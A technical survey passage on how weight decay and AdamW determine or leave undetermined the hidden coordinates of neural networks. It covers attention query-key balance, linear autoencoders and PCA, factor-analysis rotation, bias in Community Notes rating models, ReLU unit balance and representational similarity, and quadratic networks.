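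Slow balancing can't explain this imbalance either, because under gradient flow with decay, an imbalance that starts near zero stays near zero. Something in the actual updates must have created it, most likely the separate rescaling of each weight's gradient. In Pythia, the value and output matrices started out of balance by a factor of about 0.316 times the number of layers (7.6 for 24 layers) and at first moved towards balance. Kim also surveyed eleven released models, including GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, and again found that the imbalance depends on the model and on the pair of matrices.

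Kim also deliberately unbalanced a model with 1.2 billion parameters, multiplying the deepest query matrix by about 67 and dividing its key matrix by the same number, with smaller factors in earlier layers. This made the ratio of norms about 4,400 times larger without changing the function. After 10,000 AdamW steps with decay 0.1, the largest query–key ratio in any layer was still 68, compared with 1.03 in an unedited run. The run was too short for decay to restore the balance even in theory, because the learning rate never exceeded 0.0003, and at that rate the imbalance can fall by a factor of at most 1.8 in 10,000 steps under the gradient-flow law.

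### What AdamW does to the axes

When training with the L2 penalty settles, each weight θᵢ satisfies gᵢ + λθᵢ = 0, where gᵢ is its average gradient. AdamW rescales the gradient but not the decay, so if we ignore noise and a small constant in the divisor, it settles where

gᵢ + λ√vᵢ θᵢ = 0.

Here vᵢ is AdamW's running average of the squared gradient, so each weight in effect has its own penalty strength, λ√vᵢ. If all the vᵢ are equal, the condition is the same as for L2, with a different λ. Kobayashi and colleagues reach the same conclusion under simplifying assumptions. If the vᵢ differ, rotating the hidden coordinates generally changes the condition, so AdamW may determine the rotation that the L2 penalty leaves free.

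This happens even in the linear network with one input, one output and M hidden units. The gradient of each incoming weight aₘ is a common factor g times the outgoing weight bₘ. AdamW divides this gradient by √vᵢ, which is the typical size of g times |bₘ|, so the size of bₘ cancels and |aₘ| settles at the same value for every unit. The same holds for |bₘ|. With M = 2, each unit contributes half of the function, whereas the L2 penalty allowed any division. This identifies the units up to sign and order, but the equal split comes from AdamW's arithmetic and doesn't reflect anything in the data. A real head is far more complicated, and its axes could be fixed in some other way or hardly at all.

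The scales of the matrices also matter under AdamW. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K halves the gradient of W_Q and doubles that of W_K, but Adam's rescaling cancels both changes, so each matrix moves by the same amount as before. Relative to its size, W_Q then moves half as far and W_K twice as far. Kim proves that two equivalent models stay equivalent under AdamW only if the learning rate, the decay strength and Adam's small constant ε are also adjusted weight by weight. In one test, Kim divided the query matrices of GPT-2 774M by 8, multiplied the key matrices by 8 and fine-tuned the model for 200 steps. The edited model's most likely next token then differed from that of a balanced copy at 7.3 per cent of test positions, compared with 0.65 per cent for the released model fine-tuned without the edit.

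Adam's first step already depends on how the hidden coordinates are rotated. In that step, Adam moves each weight with a nonzero gradient by the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient for two hidden coordinates is (0.6, 0.8), both weights move by η. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (1, 0), only the first weight moves. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam treats two equivalent factorisations alike if they differ by reordering and sign flips, but not if they differ by a general rotation.

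Singh tested this on copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function, with each head's queries and keys rotated in one copy. Under Adam, the copies separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as two copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56 per cent in Frobenius norm. The copies stayed together under plain gradient descent and under a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights. None of these runs used weight decay, so the dependence on the axes comes from Adam itself.

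*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) both found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the whole parameter space. The usual axes therefore suit Adam, but these rotations mix weights from different parts of the network, so the results are weak evidence about the axes inside one head. Rotating a head's axes leaves the usual Gaussian distribution of initial weights unchanged, so no choice of axes can be better for Adam on average. Even if AdamW aligns a head's features with its coordinates, which feature aligns with which coordinate will depend on the random initial weights.

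## Linear autoencoders and rating models: coordinates fixed by the form of the penalty

People fit some linear models mainly to interpret their coordinates. A researcher may compress hundreds of measurements into a few hidden units and then try to name each unit. The social network X fits a nearly linear model to users' ratings of fact-checking notes and treats one of the fitted numbers as a note's quality. In both cases the data don't determine all of the coordinates, and their meaning depends on the exact form of the penalty.

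### Equal decay in a linear autoencoder

A linear autoencoder passes each data point through a narrow hidden layer and tries to rebuild it. The encoder W₁ maps m inputs to k hidden units, with k smaller than m, and the decoder W₂ maps the hidden units back to m outputs. For data with mean zero, training with weight decay minimises

average of ‖x − W₂W₁x‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

The classical method for this kind of compression is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. These are the principal directions, and a data point's coordinates along them are its principal components. We write σᵢ² for the variance along direction i and assume that no two variances are equal.

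Without a penalty, the best autoencoder projects the data onto the space spanned by the first k principal directions. Its hidden units can be any k independent combinations of the first k components. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show what weight decay changes. Every critical point then has W₁ = W₂ᵀ, and if σₖ² is larger than λ, the global minima are

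W₂ = UDQᵀ, W₁ = QDUᵀ.

The columns of U are the first k principal directions, D is diagonal with entries √(1 − λ/σᵢ²), and Q is any rotation or reflection.

A calculation for a single direction gives the entries of D. If the network multiplies a component of variance σ² by p, the error is σ²(1 − p)². The smallest penalty that achieves the factor p is 2λp, as in the scalar network. The sum of error and penalty is smallest at p = 1 − λ/σ², or at zero if λ exceeds σ². With λ = 1, the network multiplies a component of variance 9 by 0.889 and one of variance 4 by 0.75, and removes any component with variance below 1.

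Q is the same arbitrary rotation found in two-layer linear networks, so a hidden unit may respond to one principal component or to a mixture of several.

Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, proposed a way to recover the individual principal directions from the trained weights. This surprised Kunin and colleagues, because an autoencoder without a penalty determines only the space those directions span. They then found that the code used weight decay. By their account, the theorem behind the method was retracted after they got in touch, but the method works with weight decay. The decoder is then UDQᵀ, which is already a singular value decomposition, so decomposing it returns the columns of U whatever Q is.

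It works because the penalty distorts the function. If balanced weights reproduced the projection exactly, every entry of D would be 1, and the decomposition would not determine the individual directions. Decay shrinks the low-variance directions more, which makes the entries of D unequal. The variances can also be calculated from the decoder's singular values. With λ = 1, a squared singular value of 0.889 corresponds to a variance of 1/(1 − 0.889) = 9.

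Penalising the function alone does not have this effect. Kunin and colleagues also trained autoencoders with the penalty ‖W₂W₁‖², which shrinks each component but still allows any invertible change to the hidden units. In their networks with nine hidden units, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, only separate penalties on W₁ and W₂ gave a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions.

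### Unequal decay

Decaying the hidden units at different rates is enough to make the units themselves principal components. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, give unit i its own rate λᵢ, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ and all of them below σₖ². They prove that every local minimum is a global minimum, and that at each one the first unit is the first principal component, the second unit is the second, and so on, up to scale and sign. The scale is also fixed, with component i multiplied by 1 − λᵢ/σᵢ² in the output.

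An example with two units shows why. Let the variances be 9 and 4 and the decay rates 1 and 2. A component of variance σ² carried by a unit with rate λ adds 2λ − λ²/σ² to the sum of error and penalty. If the unit with the lower rate carries the component of variance 9, the total is 4.89. The opposite assignment gives 5.31. The larger component needs longer weight vectors, so the total is smaller when those vectors are penalised at the lower rate.

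Mixed units cost more as well. Starting from the minimum, rotate the two hidden units by an angle θ. The function stays the same, but the penalty rises by

2(λ₂ − λ₁)(p₁ − p₂) sin²θ,

where p₁ = 0.889 and p₂ = 0.5 are the factors for the two components. Here that is 0.78 sin²θ, which vanishes only when each unit is back on its own component, up to sign. Equal rates make the expression zero at every angle.

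Bao and colleagues compare this penalty with nested dropout, a training method that repeatedly picks a random position in the hidden layer and switches off all the units after it. The first units must then capture as much of the data as they can, which also puts the principal components in order. But dividing a unit's incoming weights by 2 and doubling its outgoing weights doesn't change the output of any of the shortened networks. Nested dropout therefore rules out rotations but leaves the scales free, whereas equal weight decay fixes the scales and still allows rotations.

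| Added to the reconstruction error | Changes to the hidden units that remain free |
|---|---|
| Nothing | any invertible change |
| Penalty on the norm of W₂W₁ | any invertible change |
| Equal decay | rotations and reflections |
| Unequal decay, one rate per unit | sign flips |
| Nested dropout | rescaling and sign flips of each unit |

The contrast between equal and unequal decay extends beyond autoencoders. *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions* (Bottman, Cooper and Lerario, 2023) considers linear networks with squared loss whose hidden layers have at least two units and are at least as wide as the input and output. If the best linear fit to the data isn't constant, any small enough ordinary L2 penalty leaves a continuous family of global minima. If each weight instead has its own penalty coefficient, then for typical coefficients all critical points are isolated,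 even in nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions (which excludes ReLU). Mehta and colleagues had earlier proved a version for deep linear networks that covered only critical points with no zero weights. Bottman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary L2 also isolates the critical points of general nonlinear networks.

An isolated minimum identifies the hidden units but doesn't make them interpretable. Randomly drawn penalty coefficients would also give isolated minima, but what each unit computes would then depend partly on the draw. Bao and colleagues' penalty gives principal components because it applies the same coefficient to all of a unit's weights, and so treats every direction in the input space alike.

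### Why the rotation settles slowly

The title of Bao and colleagues' paper ends with the word "eventually" because the units align slowly when the decay rates are small. The increase in penalty under rotation is a product of two differences, λ₂ − λ₁ and p₁ − p₂. Both are proportional to the decay rates, the second because p₁ − p₂ = λ₂/σ₂² − λ₁/σ₁². Dividing all the rates by 100 therefore divides the force that aligns the units by 10,000, but the force that balances encoder and decoder by only 100.

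In the example with variances 9 and 4, the loss curves about 57 times less along the rotation than along a rescaling of the first component when the decay rates are 1 and 2, and about 920,000 times less when they are 0.01 and 0.02. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the number of training steps needed in the flattest direction grows in proportion to the ratio of the two curvatures. Stronger decay would reduce this ratio, but it also distorts the function, and no rate can exceed the smallest variance that the network should keep.

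The problem gets worse with more hidden units. Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the ratio for the best possible choice of decay rates. With k hidden units and variances of k, k − 1, …, 1, the bound is about 38 for k = 5 and about 6,200 for k = 20. In practice one would not know the variances in advance, so the chosen rates would usually be worse than the best.

Their experiments agree with this analysis. On MNIST with 20 hidden units, equal decay failed to align the units with the principal components. Unequal decay did better, but it was slow under gradient descent with momentum and faster with Adam. On synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, the training time needed to reach moderate alignment rose steeply with the number of hidden units. The largest networks trained with unequal decay had not reached it after 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam.

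The loss drops quickly as the network finds the right subspace, then barely changes while the units rotate. If training stops when the loss levels off, the units may still be mixtures, even though the theorem about the minimum is correct.

Alignment is slow because the penalty is weak. The task itself is easy, since a small singular value decomposition would align the units once the network has found the subspace. Bao and colleagues also added a term to each training step that uses the correlations between hidden units to rotate the encoder and decoder together. In the limit of small steps, this term doesn't change the function, and it aligned the units much faster than unequal decay did. The combined update is not the gradient of any loss, so here the axes come from the training rule.

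Bamler and Mandt (2018), in *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, describe the general problem. If a loss has an exact rotation symmetry, its minima form a ring, and training never has to move around it because every point is equally good. A small extra term that breaks the symmetry makes one point better than the others, but the slope towards that point is slight, so training moves towards it slowly.

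The extra term can penalize change over time rather than size. Bamler and Mandt study models that represent words or films by vectors that change over time. Rotating all the vectors at any one of the T time steps together does not change the fit to the data, and a coupling term of strength λ ties each vector to its position at the next step. The vectors can then twist gradually from the first step to the last while adding very little to the coupling term. The smallest non-zero curvature of this term is 2λ(1 − cos(π/T)), or about 0.011λ for 30 steps and 0.001λ for 100. In a test with 30 steps, gradient descent reached such a twisted state after about 400 iterations and needed many more to undo it.

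Adam helped Bao and colleagues, though not enough for large hidden layers. Bamler and Mandt report that optimizers like Adam did not help them, because a rotation changes many weights at once. They instead alternate ordinary steps with steps that only rotate the vectors, which they found to be orders of magnitude faster. They report that this method let them match modern words to historical equivalents, such as "car" to "wagon", which they could not do without it. In their case the broken symmetry carried useful information, because a word's vectors from two dates are comparable only if the two sets of axes agree.

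### Are principal components findings or conventions?

When the variances along the principal components differ, only one set of perpendicular directions captures the most variance in order, so two people who run PCA on the same data will get the same directions up to sign. To that extent the directions are findings about the data, but they also depend on the units of measurement. If two variables have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the first principal direction is at 45 degrees. Recording the first variable in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and moves the direction to within 3 degrees of that variable's axis.

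Treating the components as the causes of the data is a much bigger step. Psychologists have long faced this problem in factor analysis, which models a set of test scores as x = Wz + noise. The entries of z are unobserved factors, assumed independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and the noise is independent across tests. The covariance of the scores is WWᵀ plus a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Replacing W with WQ, for any rotation Q, leaves this covariance unchanged. Since the covariance determines a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, no amount of data can distinguish W from WQ.

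Suppose verbal scores equal g + d plus noise and mathematical scores equal g − d plus noise, where g is a general ability and d is a leaning towards words. If g and d are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so are v = (g + d)/√2 and m = (g − d)/√2. A model with two unrelated abilities, v for words and m for mathematics, therefore fits the scores equally well. Researchers usually pick a rotation that makes the table of weights easy to read, for instance one that brings many weights close to zero. That may be sensible, but it assumes something about abilities that can't be tested with the scores.

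Probabilistic PCA is factor analysis with equal noise variances. Kunin and colleagues show that its solutions closely resemble those of the autoencoder with equal decay. The noise variance corresponds to λ, directions with less variance than the noise get zero weight, and the same rotation Q is left undetermined.

The impossibility depends on the factors being Gaussian. Suppose two independent causes each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. The data then lie on the four corners of a square, with variance 1 in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any direction. But the average fourth power of the coordinate at angle θ to the first cause is 1 + sin²2θ, which is 1 along the two causes and 2 halfway between them. For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, it would be 3 at every angle. Independent component analysis uses such differences, and can recover the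 causes up to order, sign and scale if the data are a noiseless invertible mixture of independent causes, of which at most one is Gaussian.

A linear autoencoder trained on squared error cannot use such differences. Its error is tr((I − M)C(I − M)ᵀ), where M = W₂W₁ and C is the covariance of the data, so training depends on the data only through C, whatever penalty is placed on the weights.

Unequal decay can therefore identify hidden units that match none of the causes. Suppose two independent causes of variance 1 act along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The principal directions of the data have variances 1.6 and 0.4, and the first lies halfway between the directions of the two causes. The first component is proportional to the sum of the causes and the second to their difference. With unequal decay rates below 0.4, an autoencoder with two hidden units has one unit for the sum and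 one for the difference. These units are fully identified, but it would be a mistake to interpret either one as a cause.

### Rating models with item offsets

In the rating models used for recommendations, reviewer i has a coordinate uᵢ, item j has a coordinate vⱼ and an offset cⱼ, and the predicted rating is uᵢvⱼ + cⱼ. The product represents taste or political agreement. The offset is the rest of the prediction, which looks like a measure of the item's quality but may not be one.

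Now add a number γ to every reviewer's coordinate and subtract γvⱼ from every offset. The prediction becomes

(uᵢ + γ)vⱼ + cⱼ − γvⱼ = uᵢvⱼ + cⱼ,

so no rating changes. The ranking of the offsets can change, however. Take two items with offsets 0.5 and 0.3 and coordinates 1 and −1. At γ = 0.2 the offsets are 0.3 and 0.5, and the second item is now ahead.

An item's offset is the rating it would get from a reviewer whose coordinate is zero. Changing γ puts a different reviewer at zero, so choosing γ means deciding who counts as neutral. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for Community Notes, X's system for deciding which fact-checking notes to display. The Community Notes model has the same form, plus an intercept for each reviewer and one for the whole data set. The system displays a note if the note's offset is high enough. The paper lists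 every parameter change that preserves all the predictions, and of these only the shift γ can alter the ranking of the notes.

Weight decay picks one value of γ. The Kempf–Ness theorem doesn't show this, because if we write each rating as the inner product of (uᵢ, 1) and (vⱼ, cⱼ), the shift is a shear whose transpose would change the fixed 1. Gamba and colleagues prove the uniqueness separately. For a fixed scale of u and v, the uniqueness is easy to see because the penalty is quadratic in γ.

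In the example with two items, the penalty on the offsets is (0.5 − γ)² + (0.3 + γ)², which is smallest at γ = 0.1, where both offsets are 0.4. The penalty on the reviewers' coordinates is smallest when their average is zero, which means γ = −μ if the original average is μ. The sum of the two penalties is smallest at a γ between 0.1 and −μ. Weight decay therefore gives the second item the larger offset exactly when μ is below −0.1, which is also when the average reviewer prefers the second item.

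With many items the bias is usually milder. Gamba and colleagues suppose that the ratings follow the model exactly, with a true quality for every note, and that quality is uncorrelated with political leaning. They also assume no separate intercepts and notes whose qualities and leanings average zero. As the penalty becomes very weak, the fitted offset of a note approaches

true quality + sμv,

apart from a constant that is the same for all notes. Here v is the note's leaning, μ is the average reviewer's position relative to a truly neutral reviewer, and s is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the reviewers are neutral on average, the ranking is correct. Otherwise, notes that lean the same way as the average reviewer are ranked too high.

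The fraction s depends on how the penalty is divided between the offsets and the reviewers' coordinates. A relatively heavy penalty on the offsets brings s near 0, so the order is close to the true one, although the estimated qualities also shrink. With a relatively heavy penalty on the reviewers' coordinates, s is near 1 and the notes are ranked as the average reviewer would rank them. Someone who tunes these two strengths to improve predictions is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, whose view counts as neutral. If quality is correlated with leaning, even a heavy penalty on the offsets does not recover the true order, as in the example with two items.

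Gamba and colleagues tested the formula on simulated ratings from 101 reviewers of 100 notes, with equal penalties on offsets and reviewers. For small μ, the fitted zero point moved by about half of μ, as predicted. At μ = 2, the predicted shift was 0.80, and two ways of measuring it gave 0.72 and 0.78. They also simulated ratings from three models that the fitted model could not match. The zero point still followed the average reviewer, but in two of the three cases a neutral average reviewer was no longer enough to recover the right ranking. They did not test the claim on real Community Notes data, where the true qualities of the notes are unknown. The deployed system also has filters and missing ratings that the theory leaves out.

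Removing weight decay would not solve the problem. For any two notes with different leanings, some value of γ reverses their order without changing any rating, so no method that uses only the ratings can determine which order is correct. Non-Gaussian data don't help either, since a shift moves the whole distribution of reviewers without changing its shape. One would have to make an assumption about where the distribution's neutral point lies, for example that it is the average.

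The difference in offset between two notes with the same leaning is the same at every γ, and a note with v near zero keeps almost the same offset. Gamba and colleagues point out that requiring approval from both sides of the political spectrum favours notes with v near zero. Information from outside the ratings can settle other comparisons. In the example with two items, an expert's judgment that the first is better by 0.2 implies γ = 0, although this treats the expert as the neutral reviewer.

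## ReLU networks: the penalty fixes scale and leaves the units in place

Rotating the hidden units of a linear network leaves its function unchanged, but in a ReLU network a rotation usually changes it. For example, a network might have two hidden units that receive x₁ and x₂ and an output that adds them. Without a nonlinearity, it computes x₁ + x₂ both before and after a 45-degree rotation of the hidden units. With ReLU units, it computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) before the rotation, which is 1 at the input (1, −1). After the rotation, one unit has no outgoing weight and the network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 at the same input.

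A ReLU unit with incoming weights w and bias b switches on at the boundary w·x + b = 0. The slope of the network's function jumps there, so knowing the function is enough to locate the boundary. Rotating the hidden units would generally move these boundaries. Rescaling a unit multiplies w and b by the same positive number, which leaves its boundary in place.

### What a unit costs

Let w now include the bias if the penalty covers biases, and let a be the unit's outgoing weights. Rescaling changes the norms ‖w‖ and ‖a‖ but not their product, which is the unit's strength. As in the scalar network, the sum of squares is smallest when the two norms are equal, and the unit's penalty is then 2‖w‖‖a‖. For example, a unit with incoming norm 5 and outgoing norm 0.2 has strength 1, so balancing the norms lowers its penalty from 25.04 to 2.

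In *PathProx*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that at a minimum-norm point every ReLU unit has equal incoming and outgoing norms, whatever the architecture. In a convolutional network, a unit here is a whole channel. For linear units, equal norms are only the diagonal part of the balance condition, and the off-diagonal part comes from rotations.

When every unit is balanced, the penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights, equals λ times the sum of the strengths. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) uses this to rewrite the training problem for a network with one output. Since rescaling a unit doesn't change the network's output, the paper limits each incoming vector to length one and replaces weight decay on both layers with the penalty λ(|a₁| + … + |a_h|) on the outgoing weights. The two problems have the same solutions up to rescaling.

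An L1 penalty, which penalizes absolute values, pushes small coefficients toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it tends to set weak coefficients to exactly zero. With several outputs, ‖aⱼ‖ replaces |aⱼ|, and a unit loses all its outgoing weights at once. Neyshabur and colleagues also use an earlier result to show that, with n training examples, some optimal network needs at most n + 1 hidden units, however many are available. In a linear network, by contrast, weight decay can remove a singular direction and leave every hidden unit active.

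In deeper networks, a matrix between two hidden layers holds the outgoing weights of one layer and the incoming weights of the next. Yang and colleagues therefore pair the first matrix with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Within each pair, they replace the squared norms with the strengths of the units between the two matrices. If the number of matrices is odd, the last one keeps its squared norm. This objective has the same minimisers as weight decay, again up to rescaling.

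They also report that ordinary gradient training with weight decay seldom reaches the sparse solutions. Each decay step removes a fixed fraction of a weight, so a superfluous unit shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and shrinks slowly if the loss gradient nearly cancels the decay. Their algorithm, PathProx, instead subtracts a fixed amount from the norm of a unit's outgoing weights, and sets those weights to zero if the norm is smaller than that amount. In their experiments, PathProx lowered the weight decay objective faster and left fewer active units. A small unit in a conventionally trained network may therefore be one that would be absent at the minimum of the objective.

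### Copies of a unit

The L1 form also explains why parallel copies can replace a ReLU unit without raising the penalty, as Kobialka and colleagues found, and so why the penalty doesn't fix the number of units. For example, a unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 2 computes 4·ReLU(x) and has a squared norm of 8. Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 1.2 and one with both equal to 1.6. They compute 1.44·ReLU(x) and 2.56·ReLU(x), which add up to the same function, and their squared norms, 2.88 and 5.12, add up to 8. In general, a copy that contributes a share c of the original output has √c times the original weights, and any non-negative shares that add up to one leave the function and the penalty unchanged. The penalty stays the same because it is linear in the strengths. A penalty on squared strengths would be lower with many copies, and one on their square roots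 would be lower with a single unit.

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer and no biases. He shows that if a function meets a non-degeneracy condition, the minimum-norm networks that compute it differ only in the order of their units, how units are split into parallel copies, and the number of added units whose weights are all zero. More data would not determine how a unit is divided among its copies, because the division remains undetermined even when the function is known exactly.

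The copies are easy to merge. Units with the same boundary and active side compute the same feature up to scale, so we can add their contributions and treat them as a single unit. In a trained network the copies may be only nearly parallel, so deciding which ones to merge takes some judgment.

### One function, almost any geometry

Much more can vary without a penalty. Researchers often describe a hidden layer by a similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between the layer's responses to a set of inputs, and compare it with the matrix from another network or from brain recordings. In a two-layer linear network at minimum norm, the function the network computes determines this matrix. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study how far the function determines the matrix in networks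 with one nonlinear hidden layer.

They show that the function-preserving changes they consider affect the hidden features only by scaling them, duplicating them, or adding new ones. An added unit can have zero outgoing weights or belong to a group whose outputs cancel. These auxiliary units don't affect the output, but they still contribute to the similarity matrix, and scaling up their incoming weights lets them dominate it.

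Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by correlating the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices. For ReLU networks, they prove that the range of attainable correlations grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. Suppose the P test inputs are affinely independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to one. Then a network can get arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference matrix, provided it has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the function needs, which is 189 for 20 images.

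If the inputs are affinely independent, one can choose incoming weights that make a unit respond equally to two chosen inputs and to none of the others. This unit raises a single off-diagonal entry of the similarity matrix. Adding a unit of suitable size for each pair reproduces any pattern, and the function stays the same if the added units have zero outgoing weights.

The result can fail when the inputs are not affinely independent. For example, if the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its response is the average of the other two. No ReLU network, however wide, can therefore correlate positively with a reference in which the responses to −1 and 1 are alike and 0 gets no response. Affine independence is common for images, since almost any 785 images with 784 pixels satisfy it, but it fails for large test sets with few input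 dimensions.

### What the penalty restores

Weight decay removes the auxiliary features. For each boundary q, let β_q be the sum of ‖w‖a over all units that have this boundary, whichever side they are active on. This vector is proportional to the jump in the function's slope at the boundary, so the function determines it. Theiss and colleagues prove that the squared norm of the weights is at least

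2(‖β₁‖ + ‖β₂‖ + …).

Balancing a unit's incoming and outgoing norms reduces its penalty to twice its strength, as before, and by the triangle inequality the strengths of the units on one boundary add up to at least ‖β_q‖. A network reaches the resulting lower bound on the penalty when every unit has equal incoming and outgoing norms, the outgoing vectors on each boundary all point in the direction of β_q, and units on boundaries where β_q is zero have all their weights equal to zero.

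Suppose the units on each boundary are all active on the same side, and let f_q(x) be the response of a unit on boundary q whose incoming vector has length one. At the minimum, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ in the hidden layer is the sum over all boundaries of ‖β_q‖ f_q(x) f_q(x′). Each feature is thus weighted by ‖β_q‖, the size of its effect on the slope of the output. The shares of parallel copies don't appear in the sum because they add up to one.

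The theorem compares only weight settings that are connected by the symmetries in the paper, and Theiss and colleagues caution that other weight settings may compute the same function. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the symmetries connect all the settings that do. If two such networks agree on all inputs, they have the same slope jumps and hence the same β_q. The rest of the function, a linear part plus a constant, must also agree, so by the paper's criterion the two networks are in the same orbit. The caution still applies to deeper networks and to other nonlinearities.

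### When the minimum is not unique

A boundary doesn't determine which side its unit is active on. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have the same boundary and differ only by the linear function z, which other units may be able to supply. Two conditions limit this freedom.

The feasibility condition requires that units on boundaries with non-zero β_q can reproduce the whole function, including its linear part, at the lower bound and within the available width. A linear function violates this condition because it has no creases, so the bound is zero, but the network needs non-zero weights to compute it. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a pair of opposed ReLU units can replace each linear unit, and the pairs can be rotated as in the linear network without changing the function or the penalty. For diag(4, 1), four ReLU units give a squared norm of 20, both with one pair for each input and with the pairs rotated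 by 45 degrees. No ReLU network can do better, because the linear part of its output has a nuclear norm of at most half the summed strengths, and the nuclear norm here is 5. Weight decay can therefore leave a layer's ReLU units undetermined wherever the layer acts linearly.

The independence condition concerns the matrices β_q w_qᵀ, where w_q is the incoming vector of length one, bias included. If they are linearly independent and the minimum is feasible, Theiss and colleagues prove that all minimum-norm networks have the same similarity matrix, and that it stays the same at every larger width. Their counterexample is the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

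ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Replacing x by −x gives the same function with the active side of every unit reversed. After balancing, both networks have the minimum squared norm, about 9.66. At x = 2, all three original units are active and none of the reversed units are. With six or more hidden units, any mixture of the two networks is also a minimum. So the condition used so far, that the units have distinct boundaries, does not make them unique up to order and scale.

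Independence is sufficient but not necessary. It is also hard to satisfy, because there can be no more independent matrices than there are entries in each matrix, and each has only (inputs + 1) × outputs entries. A network with two inputs and one output can therefore satisfy it with at most three boundaries. The guarantee will often not apply to wide networks with few outputs.

Where both conditions hold, the features survive every change that preserves function and norm, although a single unit does so only after its copies have been merged. For a fixed function, every network needs at least one unit on each boundary where the slope jumps, so these boundaries also survive a change of penalty, but the features' weights depend on which penalty is used. Theiss and colleagues also consider a penalty on the squared hidden responses to a given set of inputs, in place of the squared incoming weights.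 At its minimum, when it exists, a feature's weight is ‖β_q‖ divided by the norm of its responses to those inputs.

### Six networks for one task

Whether the features match anything in the task is a separate question, which the paper's main example illustrates. The XOR task has four inputs, (±1, ±1), and the network must detect whether the two signs differ. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units and an output bias, using Adam on the loss alone. The 296 that converged fell into six types. Three types depend only on x₂ − x₁ and three only on x₁ + x₂.

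All six functions satisfy both conditions, so each has a single minimum-norm geometry at every width of two or more units. The paper scales them to give exactly the same outputs on the four inputs. At that scale, the formula for the minimum penalty gives the last column of the table, which omits the output bias because it has the same size in all six.

| Hidden units | Networks using x₂ − x₁ | Networks using x₁ + x₂ | Smallest squared norm |
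|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of one boundary | 83 | 88 | 4 |
| Two parallel boundaries | 57, in two types | 68, in two types | 7.46 |

Among these six, weight decay would favour the two types in the first row, but it does not distinguish between them. One computes |x₂ − x₁|/√2 minus a constant, and its hidden units respond only when the signs differ. The other computes a constant minus |x₁ + x₂|/√2, and its units respond only when the signs agree. Someone who examined the networks would correctly call the first one's units detectors of unequal signs and the second one's detectors of equal signs. In each network, the function and the penalty together determine the features. But the four training examples are equally compatible with both functions, so the task requires neither set of features.

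## Quadratic networks with fixed output weights: hidden units stay undetermined

A ReLU unit leaves a crease in the network's function, and the crease shows where the unit is. A unit that squares its input leaves no crease, because a sum of squares is smooth everywhere. The networks in this section have one output and compute

f(x) = s₁(w₁·x)² + … + s_h(w_h·x)².

Training adjusts the incoming weights wᵢ, while each output weight sᵢ stays fixed at +1 or −1. The output weight can't be rescaled to offset a change in the size of wᵢ, so weight decay can't balance the sizes of the two.

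### The interaction matrix

Multiplying out the squares gives f(x) = xᵀMx, with

M = s₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + s_h w_h w_hᵀ = WᵀSW.

The rows of W are the hidden units, and S is the diagonal matrix of signs. In the interaction matrix M, the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ² in f, and 2Mᵢⱼ is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. The function and M therefore determine each other.

The data may not determine the interaction matrix M. *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification* (2021) gives a condition under which they do. For every symmetric matrix Δ, the average of (xᵀΔx)² over the inputs must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared Frobenius norm of Δ. When Δ is the difference between the learned M and the true M, that average is the network's mean squared error, so a small error means that the two matrices are close. Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates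 of variance 1 meet the condition. It fails when every coordinate is 1 or −1, because x₁² and x₂² both equal 1 on every input, and 4x₁² + x₂² therefore fits the same data as 5x₂².

### All output weights equal to one

If every sign is +1, then M = WᵀW and

‖W‖² = tr(WᵀW) = tr M.

The right-hand side depends only on the function f, so all the weight settings that compute f have the same squared norm, and every point of the fibre is a minimum-norm point. Weight decay still influences which function the network learns, because it favours a small trace, but it does not favour any of the weight settings that compute that function over the others.

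The fibre consists of rotations and reflections of a single network. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products of the columns of W, so if W and W′ have the same number of units and WᵀW = W′ᵀW′, their columns have the same lengths and pairwise angles. Some rotation or reflection Q therefore gives W′ = QW. In a two-layer linear network, the fibre also contained stretches, which weight decay removed. A quadratic network has no stretches because the two factors of M are transposes of each other, so one can't grow while the other shrinks.

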